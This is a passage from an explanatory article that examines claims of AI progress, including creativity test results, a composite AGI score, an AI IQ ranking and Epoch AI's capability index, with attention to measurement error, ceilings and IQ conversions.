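In the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker names ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible, and a program scores how far apart they are. Each model took it 100 times with the main prompt. GPT-4o's average score was at the 43rd percentile of 8,907 people. In 2023, another researcher had found that GPT-4's average score was at the 83rd percentile.

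Random error can't explain this drop. GPT-4o's single runs had a standard deviation of 17 percentile points, but the average of 100 runs has a standard error of only 1.7. A difference in prompt wording could explain part of the drop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average fell from the 78th percentile to the 49th when the researchers removed the test's name from the prompt and left the instructions the same. GPT-4o lost only about 6 points from the same change, but the 2023 study may have differed in other ways.

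GPT-4o is only one of GPT-4's successors, so comparing the two is also weak evidence about the field as a whole. The top three models in 2025 were Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an early version of Grok, all at about the 82nd percentile. GPT-4 had the same result in 2023, so the best score on this test seems not to have changed.

The other test was the Alternate Uses Task, which the plastic bottle experiment also used. On a five-point scale, GPT-4's originality averaged 3.22 in 2023 and GPT-4o's averaged 3.67 in 2025. Haase and colleagues count this as no change because the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.059). The published statistics imply that each average rests on only five objects, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.92. A rise of nearly half a point that just misses the significance threshold is better described as indeterminate. If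 both models were given the same five objects, comparing their scores object by object might have settled whether originality rose.

The models' scores varied widely from run to run on both tests. GPT-4.5 averaged the 75th percentile on the noun task but fell below the average person in 6 of its 100 runs, and every other model except Llama 3.3 also did so at least once. A researcher who ran GPT-4o once in each of two years could have reported a gain or a loss of 25 percentile points even if the model had not changed.

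Haase and colleagues also found that only 3 of 1,061 responses on the uses task reached the top 10% of human results, and concluded that people are about 36 times as likely to be highly original. But each response seems to have been a whole list of ideas for one object, and the prompts asked for 100 ideas. The average of a long list is rarely extreme, so this comparison may be unfair to the models.

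These results conflict less with those from the detective game than they seem to. The two studies measured different abilities, and the newest models in the creativity study date from February 2025, before o3 and GPT-5 produced the highest scores on the detective cases. The later experiment with the plastic bottle included newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but it used a single object and other prompts, so its scores can't extend the trend. It is still unclear whether creativity scores have risen since early 2025.

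### One number for general ability

Other claims of progress combine many tests into a single score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10%, so a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

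| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Recall from long-term memory | 4 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |

Hendrycks and colleagues report no margin of error for the totals. They describe tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and they accept that another grader might arrive at a different total. The 30-point gain would be unreliable if each total had a standard error of 11 points. If graders' errors on the ten abilities were independent, that would mean a typical error of 3.4 points out of 10 on each ability. Graders are unlikely to disagree that much about an ability such as whether a model can process audio.

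The researchers acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. Other weights would change the size of the gain, but none could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 scored at least as high on every ability. The gain could range from zero, if only storing new memories counted, to 70 percentage points, if only reasoning did. With equal weights it is 30 points, a third of which comes from hearing and vision, where GPT-4 scored zero.

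The website AI IQ, created by the entrepreneur Ryan Shea, uses the hand-set curves mentioned earlier to express a similar total as an IQ. According to VentureBeat, it sorts 12 benchmarks into abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning and averages the four results. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 led with about 136, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 132. GPT-4 Turbo had an estimated IQ of about 75 in October 2023, so the estimates rose by roughly 60 points in 30 months.

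Critics quoted by VentureBeat object that models' abilities are far too uneven to sum up in one number. One pointed out that GPT-5.5 had topped a hard knowledge benchmark but failed half the time on a test of reading clocks. Another complained that the site doesn't fully explain how it made and checked its curves. The article mentions no margin of error for any of the IQs.

The site also deliberately lowers a model's IQ when a benchmark score is missing, so that a company can't improve its standing by leaving out a bad result. That is sensible for comparing current models, but several of the 12 benchmarks didn't exist in 2023, and older models may never have been tested on them. If so, part of the 60-point rise could come from this penalty. It surely doesn't explain the whole rise, but a reader can't tell how much it contributes.

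### An index with published intervals

Epoch AI, the research group mentioned earlier, goes furthest in publishing errors. Its capability index comes from a statistical model that psychologists developed for comparing students who took different exams. Epoch AI gives the formula as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

Each AI model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope describes how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on it and one with a capability of 150 should score 72%.

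Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. This produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the middle 90% of that range as a *credible interval*. The interval is wider for a model with few or conflicting benchmark results. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models therefore have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

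With intervals, a reader can check which differences matter:

| | Index | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

When Claude Fable 5 came out, ProPakistani correctly reported that it had taken first place on Epoch AI's index from GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 points to 160. (Both scores have since risen slightly, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index whenever new results come in.) But the two models' intervals overlap almost completely. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the probability that Claude Fable 5 is really ahead is about 61%, so the ranking is only weak evidence of a real lead.

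GPT-5.4 Pro scored 14 points higher than o3 on the Mensa Norway IQ test, which is about the most that measurement error could plausibly produce. On Epoch AI's index, it scored 11.5 points higher with a standard error of about 1.8, so the difference is more than six times what error would typically produce. GPT-5.4 Pro was clearly better, but the IQ test was too short to show it convincingly.

Thirteen reasoning models each set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, and Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year. The standard errors of their scores average about 1.5 points. If these errors are independent, the formula for a slope gives the trend a standard error of 0.8 points a year, which is too small for random error to explain the trend.

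The intervals do not cover every source of error. Epoch AI acknowledges in its FAQ that companies can tune their models to particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate those models. Companies may also publish only their best results, which Epoch AI partly counters by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

Test settings are another source of error. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the published score for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 65%. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. It attributes the gap to differences in settings, but couldn't determine which settings were responsible because other evaluators often don't report their prompts or temperatures. A standard error calculated from repeated runs with the same settings doesn't account for differences between settings, such as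 this 10-point gap.

The claims of progress differ widely in what they tell readers about error:

| Source | Reported change | Error published with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jaš | About 60 IQ points in 16 months | None |
| Leelawat and Griffin | Lowest quarter of people to about the top 5% | Runs, questions and the sample of people |
| Haase and colleagues | No clear gain in creativity | Spread between runs, and two prompts |
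| Hendrycks and colleagues | 27% to 57% of AGI | None |
| AI IQ | About 60 IQ points in 30 months | None mentioned by VentureBeat |
| Epoch AI | 14 index points a year | A 90% interval for each model, relative to two others |

### How error can hide a gain

Measurement error can conceal real gains as easily as it can create the false ones that sceptics point to. Suppose a new model's true score is 10 points higher than its predecessor's and each observed score has a standard error of 5. The observed difference has to reach 13.9 points to count as reliable, which will happen only about 29% of the time, so most comparisons would miss a real gain of two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the real gain is 5 points, the newer model will score lower than its predecessor in about one comparison in four. The indeterminate result for GPT-4o's originality may be an example of a real gain hidden by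 error.

A test's ceiling can only lower the scores of the better models, so it makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose that ten models' true scores rise steadily from 110 to 150 over two years, but the test has a maximum score of 136, as Tracking AI's unpublished test does. The last four models all score 136. A line fitted to the ten scores rises by 14 points a year, although the true rate is 20. Looking at only the last four scores would suggest that progress had stopped.

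The detective game also has a ceiling, which is below the nominal maximum of 3 because nobody can answer most questions before seeing the evidence. Leelawat and Griffin estimate that the highest achievable score is at least 2.45, and they expected the best models to reach it by the end of 2026.

AI systems have also progressed on tasks outside tests made for people. In 2026, for example, they solved mathematical problems that had long been open. When a program can check every step of a proof, the evidence of progress doesn't depend on a test score.

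### Better models and IQ points

The evidence that models improved is much stronger than the evidence that they gained 60 IQ points. A researcher can show that one model is better than another at a kind of problem by testing both on enough of the same problems. To express the difference in IQ points, the researcher must also convert the scores to the human scale, and different conversions give different answers.

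Whether progress seems to accelerate can depend entirely on the curve used to convert benchmark scores to IQs. For example, if three models released a year apart score 20%, 50% and 80% on a benchmark, one curve might convert these scores to IQs of 90, 110 and 130, and another to 100, 105 and 130. Both curves put the models in the same order, but the first gives a steady rise of 20 points a year, while the second gives a rise of 5 points followed by one of 25.

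Published IQ figures for language models disagree. In mid-2026, VentureBeat reported an IQ for Gemini 3.1 Pro of about 131 on AI IQ and 141 on a ranking based on the Mensa test. The rise in scores works out to 24 points a year on AI IQ and 45 on Tracking AI's public test. These rates cover different periods, which may explain some of the gap, but the scales also differ. Readers can't tell from these figures how many IQ points models gain each year.

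Using real human norms reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because a model's standing relative to people depends heavily on the test. GPT-4o was at about the 15th percentile on the detective cases, the 43rd for naming unrelated nouns and the 78th for thinking of unusual uses. If these percentiles were exact, they would correspond to IQs of 84, 97 and 112. More runs would make each percentile more precise, but the tests would still disagree.

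Epoch AI does not use the human scale. It compares its index to an IQ test in spirit but warns that the values are meaningful only for comparing models or rates of progress. By that standard, the gain of 14 points a year for reasoning models is informative when compared with the 6 points a year for models that answer directly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. This finding still depends on the formula that defines the scale, since a different formula could stretch or shrink the upper part.

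Comparing the index with an outside measure helps show what its points mean. According to Epoch AI, when the index was new, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. If that relationship still held, a gain of 14 points a year would mean that models could complete tasks about seven times as long each year. That claim can be checked against what models do at work, unlike a claimed gain of 60 IQ points.
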